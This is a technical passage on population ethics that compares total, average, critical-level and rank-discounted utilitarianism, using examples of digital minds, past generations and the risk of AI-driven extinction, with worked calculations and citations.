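The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known objection to total utilitarianism. The theory implies that for any population with excellent lives, some larger population with lives barely worth living would be better, because its total welfare is higher. Parfit called this the **Repugnant Conclusion**. For example, a thousand people with a welfare of 20 each have a total of 20,000, and slightly more than two million minds at 0.01 each would exceed it. Digital minds make the example less far-fetched, because a company could copy them cheaply.

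A positive critical level avoids this result but leads to what the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named the **Very Sadistic Conclusion**, that for any population with terrible lives, some population with good lives is worse. With $c = 2$, each mind at 1 lowers the score by 1. A thousand people in agony at −100 score −102,000, so a population of 102,001 minds at 1, all with lives worth living, ranks below them.

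Both conclusions arise because enough people at one level can outweigh anything. Under rank-discounting, $n$ people at level $z$ score

$$\bigl(u(z)-u(c)\bigr)\,\frac{\beta(1-\beta^n)}{1-\beta},$$

and the fraction never exceeds $\beta/(1-\beta)$, which is 9 when $\beta = 0.9$. With $c = 0$, minds at 0.01 can never score more than 0.09 together, while a single person at 20 scores 18. With $c = 2$, minds at 1 can never score less than −9, while a single person at −100 scores −91.8.

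The limit doesn't remove every comparison of this kind. With $c = 2$, twelve minds at welfare level 1 score −6.5 and one person at −5 scores −6.3, so the twelve good lives still rank below the bad one. Setting $c = 0$ prevents this, because populations of good lives then score above zero and populations of bad lives score below it.

Average utilitarianism also avoids both conclusions, but it can favour creating a miserable life. If two people each have a welfare level of −10, adding someone at −5 raises the average. Average utilitarianism also ranks one person at 10.1 above a million people at 10, which is called the **Reversed Repugnant Conclusion**. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed a compromise that multiplies the average by a number that grows with population size, possibly at a slowing rate. Asheim and Zuber prove that every criterion of this form leads to the Repugnant or the Very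 Sadistic Conclusion, unless it sometimes favours adding a life not worth living.

Criteria that weight people by rank can avoid the Repugnant, Very Sadistic and Reversed Repugnant Conclusions even if the weights don't shrink by a constant factor. Asheim and Zuber (2018), in *Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics*, study a family of such criteria that also subtract a critical level. A member of this family avoids all three conclusions exactly when the weights have a finite sum and the second-worst-off person has some weight. For example, a planner could let the weights fall in equal steps to zero at the thousandth rank, though nobody above that rank would then count.

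### The seven axioms

Asheim and Zuber (2014) proved that a ranking of finite populations satisfies their seven conditions exactly when it has the rank-discounted form, for some $\beta$ between 0 and 1, some $c \geq 0$ and some continuous, increasing $u$.

1. **Order.** The ranking is complete and transitive.
2. **Continuity.** Among populations of the same size, arbitrarily small changes in well-being don't reverse a strict preference.
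3. **Suppes–Sen.** Sort two populations of the same size from worst-off to best-off. If one has at least as high a level at every rank and a higher level at some rank, it is better.
4. **Existence independence of the best-off.** Adding the same person to two populations of the same size leaves their ranking unchanged if nobody in either is better off than that person.
5. **Existence independence of the worst-off.** Adding the same person to any two populations leaves their ranking unchanged if nobody in either is worse off than that person.
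6. **Existence of a critical level.** There is a level $c$, no lower than neutral, and a population size for which adding a person at $c$ makes no difference, provided nobody already lives above $c$.
7. **Existence of egalitarian equivalence.** If one population is better than another, there is some level $z$ such that equal populations at $z$ rank strictly between them, and such populations can be as large as one likes.

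Critical-level utilitarianism satisfies the first six axioms. It also satisfies existence independence in full, so a planner who uses it can ignore anyone the choice does not affect. Axioms 4 and 5 allow this only when the unaffected people are the best-off or the worst-off. Under rank-discounting, a choice can therefore depend on people it does not affect.

The seventh axiom rules out unlimited weight. Three people at 10 have a total of 30, and two people at 10 have a total of 20. If $z$ is positive, the total of $n$ people at $z$ eventually passes 30 and stays above it. If $z$ is zero or negative, the total never reaches 20. Total utilitarianism therefore fails the axiom. Under rank-discounting with $\beta = 0.9$ and $c = 0$, the two populations score 24.4 and 17.1. The score of $n$ people at 2 approaches 18 as $n$ grows, so it stays between those two scores from $n = 29$ on.

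The seventh axiom rules out the Repugnant Conclusion only in combination with the first six, so it doesn't simply assume the desired result. Asheim and Zuber describe a criterion that satisfies the seventh axiom but still leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. It uses total welfare when the number of people is even and average welfare when it is odd.

### What the limit costs

Parfit's **Mere Addition Principle** holds that adding people with lives worth living, while everyone else stays at the same level, never makes a population worse. Rank-discounting violates it, as the ten minds at 1 show. But keeping the principle also causes a problem, as the philosopher Erik Carlson proved. If we add ten thousand minds at 0.1 to three people at 10, the principle implies that the result is no worse. The average is then about 0.103, so a population of the same size with everyone at 0.11 has a higher average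 and no inequality. If that makes it better, then 10,003 lives at 0.11 are better than three at 10, which is very close to the Repugnant Conclusion. *Revisiting variable-value population principles* extends the conflict between mere addition and avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion to a large class of criteria.

A planner who cares about equality has some reason to give up the principle, since adding very poor lives to a rich population increases inequality. But rank-discounting goes further than that reason supports. In the example, adding ten minds at 1 lowers the score from 24.4 to 14.4, while adding a single mind at −8 lowers it only to 14.8. By this criterion, a company choosing between the two should create one life of serious suffering rather than ten lives worth living.

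Asheim and Zuber show that if $u$ has an upper limit, adding some number of sufficiently terrible lives is always worse than adding any number of good ones. This rules out the most extreme cases but not the one above. The economist Dean Spears and the philosopher Mark Budolfson argue that the Repugnant Conclusion offers no guidance for choosing among criteria. The choice between ten minds at 1 and one at −8 lends their view some support, because a criterion that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion in Parfit's example can give an equally disturbing answer in another case.

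The limit on total weight also affects how many minds to create with a given amount of computing power. Asheim and Zuber analyse how to divide a fixed stock of consumption among a population when the planner also chooses its size. The same model applies to 100 units of computing power, if a mind needs 1 unit for a neutral life and each further unit raises its well-being by 1. Let $u(x) = -1/(x+1)$, so that extra well-being adds less and less utility, and let $c = 0$.

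| Criterion | Best number of minds with 100 units | With 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 50 | 5,000 |
| Rank-discounted, β = 0.9 | 21 | 66 |

With 100 units of computing power, total utilitarianism recommends 50 minds that each consume 1 unit, while rank-discounting recommends 21 that each consume about 3.8. Giving more priority to the badly off makes total utilitarianism spread resources more thinly. If each 1% rise in consumption cuts the value of an extra unit by about 10% instead of 2%, its best plan has about 77 minds at 0.3 units each. Rank-discounting avoids this crowding, but a hundredfold increase in computing power only raises its recommended number of minds from 21 to 66. Someone who thinks that more good lives make a better world will find that far too few.

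### How to record extinction

Early extinction scored 0 under rank-discounting because its stream contained infinitely many generations at zero. If the list contains only people who actually live, and one person stands for each generation, early extinction becomes (30, 30). Steady becomes an endless line of people at 10, whose score is the limit for longer and longer finite lines. With linear utility and $c = 0$, early extinction is better when

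$$30(\beta+\beta^2) > 10(\beta+\beta^2+\beta^3+\cdots) = \frac{10\beta}{1-\beta}.$$

This simplifies to $\beta^2 < 2/3$, so a planner with $\beta$ below about 0.82 prefers extinction after two generations to lives at 10 forever.

Discounting by date gives the same threshold, because sorting changes nothing when everyone in a population lives at the same level. Rank-discounting's strong preference for survival over early extinction therefore came entirely from the zeros. Its low score for boom then decline doesn't depend on the zeros, because people in that future continue to live at level 4.

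With a higher critical level, early extinction ranks higher over a wider range of $\beta$. At $c = 2$, the threshold for $\beta$ rises to about 0.85. At $c = 10$, people in the steady world add nothing to the score, and early extinction ranks higher at every $\beta$.

Average utilitarianism is even more sensitive to the coding. The average for early extinction is 0 if absent people are recorded as zeros and 30 if they are left out, compared with 10 for steady. Under total and critical-level utilitarianism, a planner can safely record each absent person at the critical level, because $u(c)-u(c)$ adds nothing to the sum and doesn't change anyone else's weight. Total utilitarianism therefore favours steady under either coding.

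In *Rank-additive population ethics*, Pivato (2019) treats the two codings as separate frameworks. The **actualist** framework includes only people who exist, while the **possibilist** framework also assigns zero to people who don't. He finds that the properties of rank-based criteria differ greatly between the two. In the actualist framework, for example, such a criterion can both avoid the Repugnant Conclusion and promote equality.

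The actualist coding is easier to defend for a criterion that gives priority to the worst-off. Possibilist zeros make people who never live the worst-off, so two generations at 30 followed by extinction count as an extremely unequal world, even though no one is there to suffer from the inequality. A planner who wants to count extinction as a great loss can appeal to the good lives it prevents. Rank-discounting limits how much those lives can add, so she may need a $\beta$ very close to 1. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* notes that additive criteria tend to give humanity's survival a high priority while non-additive ones need not, although a large background population can change this.

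### From two people to billions

The comparison above used one person for each generation. That would be harmless if copying everyone the same number of times never changed a ranking, a property called **replication invariance**. Total, average and critical-level utilitarianism have it, but rank-discounting doesn't. If a planner makes $k$ copies of each person, the copies of the person at rank $r$ have a combined weight of

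$$\beta^{k(r-1)}\bigl(\beta+\beta^2+\cdots+\beta^k\bigr).$$

The expression in brackets is the same for every $r$, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Copying everyone $k$ times therefore has the same effect as replacing $\beta$ with $\beta^k$. At $\beta = 0.9$, ten copies of each person lower the effective discount factor to about 0.35, and a hundred copies lower it to about 0.00003.

With two people in each generation, $\beta = 0.9$ is equivalent to a factor of 0.81 with one person in each. That is below the threshold of 0.82, so early extinction ranks above steady. With eighteen people in each generation, the equivalent factor falls below 1/6 and the planner rejects early sacrifice.

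As $k$ grows, $\beta^k$ approaches zero. Asheim and Zuber show that for any two populations and any fixed $\beta$, enough copies make the ranking agree with **critical-level leximin**. It applies leximin until the smaller population runs out. If every comparison is a tie, the ranking depends on whether the extra people in the larger population live above or below $c$.

Asheim and Zuber reject critical-level leximin because it ranks one person above any population whose worst-off member is slightly worse off, however many excellent lives that population contains. Their own criterion, rank-discounting, ranks a million people at 10 well above one person at 10.1, but it has the same flaw once the smaller group has a few dozen members. At $\beta = 0.9$ and $c = 0$, forty-four people at 10.1 score slightly over 90 and rank above eight billion people at 10, who score just under 90.

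Small losses to a modest number of badly off people can also outweigh enormous gains to everyone else. Suppose the hundred worst-off people each lose a hundredth of a unit. All the people above them, even if there are billions, together have less than 0.003% of the weight, so each would have to gain about 376 units to make up for the loss.

In 2018 Asheim and Zuber defended giving up replication invariance by proving that a rank-based criterion that keeps it and meets some standard conditions must fall into one of Fleurbaey and Tungodden's two tyrannies, by the worst-off or by the many. Rank-discounting avoids both in their test, which considers a large sacrifice or gain for a single person. The example with a hundred people suggests that this test is too easy to pass, because rank-discounting leaves substantial weight for everyone else when one person in eight billion loses, but not when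 a hundred do.

A planner can avoid these results by setting $\beta$ extremely close to 1. For a generation of eight billion people to have a combined discount factor of 0.9, each person's $\beta$ must be only about 13 trillionths below 1. If all eight billion have a welfare level of 10, adding digital minds then improves the world when their welfare is above 1. With $\beta = 0.9$ per person, that threshold rises to almost exactly 10. Two planners who both describe their discount factor as 0.9 can therefore disagree about adding digital minds with welfare between 1 and 10, if one applies the factor to each person and the other applies it to a whole generation.

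### Ranking people or generations

Ranking generations by average welfare hides inequality within them. Suppose a generation contains eight billion humans at welfare level 20 and eighty billion digital minds at level 1, for an average of about 2.7. A planner who ranks generations this way treats it the same as a generation in which all 88 billion live at that average, whereas one who ranks individuals puts the digital minds near the bottom and gives them most of the weight.

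Using generations also leaves the population question unanswered. Creating the eighty billion minds lowers the generation's average welfare from 20 to 2.7 but raises its total from 160 billion to 240 billion. The planner must therefore choose a population criterion before she can give the generation a number to rank. Digital minds might not belong to a generation in the usual sense, since an operator could run one for an hour, pause it for a century or copy it at any time.

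Ranking people has a different drawback. Asheim and Zuber note that if well-being rises over time and is equal within each generation, the discount rate between two generations increases with the size of the later one. The planner's $\beta$ gives eight billion people a combined factor of 0.9. If digital minds made every generation eleven times as large but left welfare levels unchanged, the factor would fall to about 0.31, and at eighteen times as large she would reject early sacrifice. A planner could raise $\beta$ to compensate, but if the policy itself determines how many minds exist, no single population size is the right one for setting $\beta$.

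*Infinite-horizon critical-level leximin principles* (Kamaga 2017) ranks streams of well-being without a discount factor. Each stream lists the well-being of every member of every generation, and the criteria apply leximin to everyone up to some date, pooled together. Kamaga uses an older version of critical-level leximin, due to Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson, which adds imaginary people at the critical level to the smaller population until both are the same size, then compares them. This version satisfies existence independence, so adding the same people to both populations doesn't change their ranking.

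The two versions of leximin can rank the creation of a digital mind differently. Suppose three people live at 10, the critical level is 2 and a company could add one mind at 3. Kamaga's version adds an imaginary person at the critical level to the smaller population, so it compares (3, 10, 10, 10) with (2, 10, 10, 10) and ranks creating the mind higher. The version that is the limit of rank-discounting compares the worst-off person in each actual population, who is at 3 with the new mind and at 10 without it, so it ranks not creating the mind higher. But Kamaga's version also ranks four people at 2.1 above three at 10, because 2.1 is higher than the imaginary person's 2.

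## Whether unaffected lives should alter the ranking

No choice about AI can change the lives of people who are already dead. Total and critical-level utilitarians can leave them out of the calculation, because the dead add the same amount to every option. A planner who uses average utilitarianism or rank-discounting has to include them, because the ranking of AI futures can depend on how well they lived.

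### Two independence conditions

**Existence independence** lets a planner ignore anyone who exists at the same level of well-being whatever she chooses. For any populations $x$, $y$ and $z$, it requires

$$(x,z)\succsim(y,z)\iff x\succsim y,$$

where $(x,z)$ contains everyone in $x$ and everyone in $z$. It extends separability to options with different numbers of people.

A planner who holds that unaffected lives should not alter the ranking must also use the same critical level for every population, as *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) proves. Suppose that adding a person at welfare level $c$ to some population $u$ makes $(u,c)$ exactly as good as $u$. Adding any other population $v$ to both sides makes $(u,c,v)$ as good as $(u,v)$. Removing $u$ from both sides then makes $(c,v)$ as good as $v$, so $c$ is the critical level for $v$ too. Rank-discounting violates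 this requirement, because the welfare level a new digital mind must exceed to improve the world depends on who else exists.

*Intertemporal Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert, 1995) proposes a weaker condition, **independence of the utilities of the dead**. It covers only people whose lives are over and who had the same lifetime utility under both options. Changing those utilities in the same way under both options must not change the ranking, although the number of dead people may still matter. Together with some standard conditions, it implies critical-level utilitarianism with a possibly curved $u$. If a criterion depends only on lifetime utilities and not on dates, anyone could be among the dead in some history, so a rule about the dead becomes a rule about everyone. For the same reason, Blackorby and colleagues find that this setting rules out discounting by date.

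### How four past generations reverse a ranking

The table gives rank-discounted scores at $\beta = 0.5$ with linear utility, first without a past and then with four past generations at three different levels.

| Unaffected past generations | Steady | Early sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 14 |
| Four at 4 | 4.38 | 4.63 |
| Four at 9 | 9.06 | 8.84 |
| Four at 20 | 10 | 14 |

If past generations are left out, everyone after generation 1 has half the total weight, so their gain of 10 units each adds 5 points, while generation 1's loss of 2 units subtracts 1 point. If past generations are included, they are at 9 and occupy ranks 2 to 5 in early sacrifice. This pushes the later generations to rank 6 and beyond, where their combined weight is only 1/32 and the same gain adds about 0.3 points. The effect of generation 1's loss shrinks much less. Its fall from 10 to 9 subtracts almost nothing,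 but its fall from 9 to 8 makes it the worst-off generation in history and subtracts half a point.

The four past generations at welfare level 4 take the lowest ranks in both streams, which divides every other generation's weight by 16. This shrinks the gap between the streams from 4 points to a quarter of a point but can't change its sign. Generations at level 20 don't affect the ranking either, because they are above the floor in the steady stream and join endless others at 20 in the early sacrifice stream.

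At this $\beta$, any level strictly between 8 and 12 reverses the ranking if enough past generations lived at it. The number of generations needed rises with $\beta$. At level 9, it is 43 (about 1,300 years) when $\beta = 0.9$ and 687 when $\beta = 0.99$. A planner might therefore need to know whether medieval people lived at level 7 or level 9 before deciding whether to pay for AI safety.

### The ancient Egyptians

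In a 1981 review essay, *Problems of Population Theory*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan raised this kind of objection to average utilitarianism. He imagined 10,000 living people at welfare level 1 and a choice between adding 100,000 people at 5 and adding 1,000 people at 50. The average across the living and the added people is 4.64 with the larger group and 5.45 with the smaller one. If the average also includes a million people from the recent past who lived at 1, it is 1.36 with the larger group and 1.05 with the smaller one. An average utilitarian who discovered records of those million lives would therefore have to reverse her choice about whom to create.

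Averaging over everyone who ever lives removes the dependence on records. But then, as McMahan observed, whether to have a child depends partly on how many people lived in the Stone Age and how well off they were. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears, 2023) traces the objection to McMahan's passage, and the now standard example of ancient Egyptians to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

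An egalitarian can reply that other people's welfare matters when creating a new life because it affects how unequal the world would be. McMahan anticipated this reply and allowed that a child's position among its contemporaries might matter, but he thought inequality between us and the remote past hardly could. Tarsney and colleagues develop the reply into a view on which inequality is bad only between people in a morally significant relationship, such as trading partners or members of the same political community. On this view, it might be wrong to create someone with a barely good life among much richer neighbours, but the Egyptians' welfare would still be irrelevant. So a person can accept that the Egyptians are irrelevant without accepting full existence independence.

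This defence doesn't help rank-discounting as it stands, which ranks each person against everyone, related or not. A planner also can't simply sort people into separate communities and rank within each, because a chain of relationships may connect someone alive today to an ancient Egyptian even though the two have no significant relationship with each other.

The philosopher Kalle Grill proposes averaging welfare within each generation and then adding up the averages, as economic models often do, but this method can favor a future in which everyone is worse off. Suppose the first generation has two people with welfare levels of 21 and 31, and the second has one person at 11. The averages are 26 and 11, which add up to 37. Now delay the birth of the person at 21 by one generation and make all three people 1 unit worse off. The averages become 30 and 15, which add up to 45. An operator who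 can choose when to start a digital mind could exploit this. Being born at the same time is also a poor test of relevance, since people in ancient Mesoamerica had no more to do with the Egyptians of their time than we do.

Asheim and Zuber (2022) accept the dependence on unaffected people. They say that if a criterion is not replication invariant, anyone using it to evaluate a population policy of limited scope must take account of the existence and well-being of people the policy does not affect. Their position is consistent, but it doesn't make the well-being of the ancient Egyptians seem any more relevant.

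### Counting only the future

A planner could exclude the past and rank only lives that her choice could affect. Asheim and colleagues preferred this approach for rank-discounting, although it can produce plans that the next generation may abandon. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Christian Tarsney and Teruji Thomas give an example of the same problem for average utilitarianism.

One agent must create either a person at 0, who will be dead by the time a second agent chooses, or a person at −1, who will still be alive. The second agent then creates either three people at 5 or one at 6. If the person at −1 is alive, creating three people at 5 gives the higher average (3.5 against 2.5). Otherwise, creating one person at 6 does. The first agent foresees this and creates the person at −1, because the resulting average of 3.5 is higher than the 3 she would get by creating the person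 at 0. Yet both agents would prefer the person at 0 followed by three people at 5 to this outcome.

Tarsney and Thomas also object that it is hard to recommend, on impartial grounds, an act that improves the agent's own future but makes the whole world worse. The exclusion may also achieve little, because most choices barely change how many wild animals will live at each level of welfare over the next century. Those animals would include at least $10^{12}$ mammals.

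### Large background populations

A **background population** consists of lives that the choice does not affect. More exactly, Tarsney and Thomas count how many lives there will be at each level of welfare whichever option is chosen, so the background can include future people whose identities depend on the choice. They ask how various criteria rank options as the background grows. One criterion *converges* with another if, whenever the second ranks one option above a rival, the first does so too once the background is large enough.

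For average utilitarianism the algebra is short. Let the background have $|Z|$ people whose average welfare is $c$. Adding a group $X$ with $|X|$ people and total welfare $\mathrm{Tot}(X)$ changes the average by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Tot}(X)-c\,|X|}{|X|+|Z|}.$$

The numerator is the critical-level score of $X$, with the background's average as the critical level. When $|Z|$ is far larger than any group the choice could add, the denominator is nearly the same for every option, so the numerator determines the ranking.

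Suppose ten billion people live at 1, and a planner can either raise them all to 2 or create 100 billion more people at 1.5. If no one else exists, the averages are 2 and about 1.45, and creating even more people at 1.5 would not change the order. But if there are also more than about 4.3 billion unaffected neutral lives, creating the new people gives the higher average. Tarsney and Thomas prove the same convergence for compromises like Ng's whose multiplier has an upper limit, but they cannot give a general threshold for these.

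Many egalitarian criteria subtract a penalty for inequality from total or average welfare. If the penalty varies smoothly with the distribution of welfare, then as the background population of unaffected lives grows, the criterion converges with one that adds up a separate value for each life. If, in addition, neither raising someone's welfare nor transferring welfare from rich to poor ever makes the world worse, the result is a form of **prioritarianism**, in which a gain to someone worse off counts at least as much as an equal gain to someone better off. Suppose the penalty is a quarter of the average welfare gap between two people, multiplied by the size of the population. Against a vast background, an extra unit of welfare then counts 1.5 for someone poorer than everyone in the background and 0.5 for someone richer than everyone in it. The background fixes these values, so they no longer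 depend on the other people affected by the choice.

For rank-discounted criteria, the result depends on whether the weights shrink to zero. If they fall towards a positive limit $L$, the criterion converges with total utilitarianism, as long as nobody affected is worse off than the worst-off person in the background. This is because a huge background puts everyone affected at ranks where each unit of welfare counts for about $L$.

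Under Asheim and Zuber's criterion the weights do shrink to zero. Tarsney and Thomas prove that its rankings converge with those of critical-level leximin, in the version that adds imaginary people to the smaller population. The critical level is the highest welfare level in the background. The theorem applies when the background contains a level between any two levels at stake, as well as one below and one above all of them. The four generations at 9 start this convergence by separating the generation at 8 from everyone who gains. With enough generations at 9, the loss to the generation at 8 outweighs any gain above 9.

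The results can be bizarre. With $\beta = 0.9$ and a background of 110 people at 100, creating two people at 99 ranks above creating one at 98 and another at 1,000. Adding a single person at 99.9 lowers the score by more than any number of people at 1,000 could restore. Tarsney and Thomas call this the **Snobbish Conclusion** and find it crazy, since the new life is excellent and counts against the outcome only because enough slightly better lives already exist.

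### How many unaffected lives there are

Wild mammals number at least $10^{11}$ today. Tarsney and Thomas assume that at least as many were alive throughout the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out, and that a tenth of them died each year, which gives at least $6.6\times10^{17}$ past mammals. A similar calculation for all vertebrates gives $5\times10^{20}$. By comparison, about $10^{11}$ humans have ever lived, and about $10^{17}$ more would live if today's population lasted until the Earth became uninhabitable in a billion years.

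If mammals are weighted by lifespan and by the number of neurons in the cortex, so that a mouse counts for less than a person, the minimum background population falls to about $10^{13}$, which is still a thousand times the present human population. The future population could be far larger, with estimates reaching $10^{52}$ lives for a civilisation of digital minds spread across space. But the universe is at least a hundred times larger than the part humanity could ever reach, so if civilisations are common, nearly all of them belong to the background. Tarsney and Thomas are much less confident of this than of the animal estimate.

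Average welfare in the background population is harder to guess. If small, short-lived animals dominate, it is probably close to neutral and may be slightly negative. If it is negative, an average utilitarian would count adding some lives not worth living as an improvement. If advanced alien civilisations dominate, the average could be almost anything.

### Whether survival still matters overwhelmingly

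A large background population can make survival matter as much to an average utilitarian as to a critical-level utilitarian. Tarsney and Thomas test this with an example in which ten billion people are alive now at welfare level 1, the background is neutral, and there is a one-half chance of a catastrophe that would prevent $10^{17}$ future lives at level 2. They calculate how much welfare the present generation should give up to reduce that chance slightly. The last column of the table converts their results into the reduction that would justify a 1% loss of present welfare.

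| Criterion | Background lives | Welfare per unit of probability | Cut worth a 1% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | None | 2 | 1 in 200 |
| Average | $10^{13}$ | 4,000 | 1 in 400,000 |
| Average | $10^{20}$ | 20 million | 1 in 2 billion |
| Critical-level | Any number | 20 million | 1 in 2 billion |

In the second row, the value of survival grows with the size of the background population but not with the number of future people. In the third, the background population is much larger than the future one, and average utilitarianism matches the critical-level view. So the case for giving survival enormous weight can hold without existence independence as a basic principle, as long as future lives are better than the background average. If they were worse, an average utilitarian would have an equally strong reason to prevent them.

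The argument carries over to rank-discounting only if the weights stay above a positive limit. Under Asheim and Zuber's version with $\beta = 0.9$ and $c = 0$, if thirty people anywhere in the universe have a welfare level of 21, adding any number of future lives at 20 lowers the score, however many other people live below 20. Extinction would then rank above lasting abundance. Setting $\beta$ so that a generation of eight billion has a combined factor of 0.9 raises the number of people needed at 21 from thirty to about 230 billion. Fewer humans than that have ever lived, but a few alien civilisations might together have that many people.

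### Repugnant conclusions with unaffected people

The same mathematics weakens a familiar argument for average utilitarianism, that it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. With a background of a billion neutral lives, adding 2.01 million minds at a welfare level of 0.01 each raises the average slightly more than adding a thousand people at 20 each.

Dean Spears and Mark Budolfson argue that earlier authors had no good moral reason to compare only whole populations, which excluded cases with unaffected lives by definition. Spears explained in an online discussion (Pablo 2021, *Spears & Budolfson, 'Repugnant conclusions'*) that their main theorem adds an unaffected group, such as people who have died. Every criterion that aggregates welfare and meets some basic conditions then implies a repugnant choice, including average utilitarianism, Ng-style compromises and many egalitarian views. Using still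 wider definitions, they conclude that every plausible criterion implies some repugnant conclusion, so implying one is no reason to reject a criterion.

The wider definitions matter here. Tarsney and Thomas find that, whatever the background population, Asheim and Zuber's criterion never prefers adding barely good lives to adding excellent ones in the way average utilitarianism does. It has different bad implications, such as the Snobbish Conclusion. Participants in the discussion also objected that some repugnant conclusions are worse than others, which seems right. If every criterion has some disturbing implication, a planner has to compare how disturbing they are, and avoiding Parfit's original case could still count in a criterion's favor.

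### Small inequalities and large ones

Rank weights have a further problem even when everyone is affected. Nebel and Stefánsson (2021), in *Calibration Dilemmas in the Ethics of Distribution*, show that reasonable-looking judgements about small inequalities can commit a planner to extreme judgements about large ones. They adapt the idea from the economist Matthew Rabin, who proved in 2000 that an expected-utility maximiser who always turns down a certain small, favourable bet must also turn down bets that combine a moderate loss with an enormous possible gain.

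Suppose a prioritarian theory counts each unit of a person's well-being for 10% less than the unit below it. Even this moderate-sounding discount shrinks the value of further units so fast that no gain to a person at well-being level 31, however large, makes up for one unit lost by a person at level 10.

Nebel and Stefánsson next discuss egalitarian theories, and rank-discounting illustrates the problem. With linear utility and $\beta = 0.9$, a gain of about 1.11 units to one person balances a loss of one unit to the person ranked just below. But in a population of a thousand, if the worse-off half each lose one unit, the better-off half must each gain about $8\times10^{22}$ units to compensate.

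A defender can reply that we should not apply a judgement about two people on their own to two people at adjacent welfare levels in a population of a thousand. Asheim and Zuber's case against replication invariance supports this reply, since they hold that the right trade-off may change with population size. At $\beta = 0.999$, the better-off half need to gain only about 1.65 units each. But the same $\beta$ gives almost no priority to the poorer of two people, so a planner who wants moderate answers in both cases must adjust $\beta$ to the population size.

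Weights that fall from 2 towards 1 avoid the extreme trade-off at every population size, because a gain of 2 units to each person in the better-off half is always enough to offset a one-unit loss to each person in the worse-off half. But because these weights approach a positive limit, they give almost no priority to anyone who is better off than a large enough number of unaffected people.

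## Ranking gambles between growth and extinction

The example streams so far have been certain. But a government that speeds up AI can't choose a stream of early sacrifice with certainty, because it also risks early extinction. To rank such gambles, a planner needs a rule for handling probabilities as well as a criterion for ranking certain streams.

### From certain streams to gambles

The usual rule is to score each possible stream, multiply each score by its probability and add up. Suppose a policy leads to early extinction with probability $p$ and otherwise to early sacrifice, while the alternative is steady for certain. The planner accepts the policy if

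$$p\,W(\text{early extinction})+(1-p)\,W(\text{early sacrifice})\ \ge\ W(\text{steady}).$$

At $\beta = 0.9$ with linear utility, discounting by date gives scores of 5.7 for early extinction, 18.8 for growth and 10 for declining the gamble, so she accepts any extinction probability $p$ up to 8.8/13.1, or 67%. Discounting by rank lowers the score for early extinction to 0, which reduces the limit to 8.8/18.8, or 47%.

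| Rule | Highest risk at β = 0.9 | Highest risk at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected discounted sum | 67% | Any |
| Expected rank-discounted value | 47% | 29% |
| Expected running total, no discounting | 50% | 50% |
| Worst-case maximin | None | None |

These limits follow from the invented numbers in the streams and are not estimates of how much risk anyone should accept. At $\beta = 0.5$, a planner who discounts by date accepts any risk because both outcomes score above steady. She even prefers a higher risk, since early extinction scores 22.5 and early sacrifice 14. Maximin rejects the policy even when $p$ is zero, because generation 1 falls from 10 to 8.

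The 47% limit depends on recording missing generations as zeros. If the list contains only people who live, early extinction scores 5.7 by rank too, and the limit rises to 67%. The limits also depend on the curvature of $u$. With $u(x)=\sqrt{x}$ and $\beta = 0.9$, they fall to 35% by date and 27% by rank.

Ranking gambles by expected value depends on the distances between scores as well as their order. Squaring every score leaves the order of the certain streams unchanged but raises the 67% limit to 79%. A planner who uses expected values therefore has to justify those distances, and the conditions that Koopmans or Zuber and Asheim impose on certain streams do not specify how to treat them under risk.

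### Prospects and outcomes

Taking the expected value of each history's score is an **ex post** method, because the planner judges complete outcomes first and brings in probabilities afterwards. An **ex ante** method starts with each person's prospects and then compares people. The two can disagree when the planner cares about equality. Suppose a coin toss may affect two people in one of these ways:

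| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed places | 20 and 4 | 20 and 4 |
| Toss for the better life | 20 and 4 | 4 and 20 |
| Shared fate | 20 and 20 | 4 and 4 |

The expected total is 24 in every case, so a planner who adds up well-being is indifferent between the options. An ex ante egalitarian dislikes fixed places because one person has no chance of the better life. An ex post egalitarian prefers shared fate because it is the only option in which both people are sure to end up equally well off.

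John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a planner who maximises an expected value and also respects everyone's prospects can't fully satisfy a concern for either fair chances or fair outcomes. Asheim and Zuber (2014) explain in *Probability Adjusted Rank-Discounted Utilitarianism* that those two requirements leave only weighted sums of individual expected utilities. Some economists, including Peter Diamond, relaxed the expected-value requirement to allow for fair chances, while others, including Marc Fleurbaey, gave up full respect for prospects to allow for fair outcomes.

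The AI gamble produces the same conflict. At $p = 0.4$, the expected level is 16.8 for generation 1, 24 for generation 2 and 12 for every later generation, so every generation has better prospects than in steady. Yet at $\beta = 0.5$ the expected rank-discounted value is 0.6 × 14 = 8.4, so the ex post planner refuses the gamble. If she applied rank-discounting to the expected levels instead, the gamble would score 12, and she would accept risks of up to 50%.

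Applying maximin to prospects gives an odder result, in which the planner accepts any extinction risk between about 9% and 50% but rejects any smaller risk. At a 5% risk, generation 1 expects 9.1, and she refuses. At 20%, it expects 12.4, because it lives so well in the world that goes extinct, and she accepts.

It is also doubtful that generation 3 has prospects in the ordinary sense. Its expected level of 12 averages a life at 20 with no life at all. The people in that generation exist only if humanity survives, so none of them can lose the gamble. The case for respecting prospects is therefore much stronger for people alive when the government decides.

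### How much risk faster growth can justify

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. The working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), gives the fullest account of his calculations. He ranks outcomes by the expected discounted sum of everyone's utility, with death counted as zero.

In the simpler of its two models, a planner chooses how many years $T$ to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption by a rate $g$ and carries a risk $h$ of extinction. All the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and survivors then consume the same amount for ever. She maximises $e^{-hT}u(c_0e^{gT})$, and the best stopping point satisfies

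$$\frac{u(c)}{c\,u'(c)}=\frac{g}{h}.$$

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 in the United States, where a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and annual consumption per person is about $40,000. The discount rate and population size scale total welfare, so neither affects the choice.

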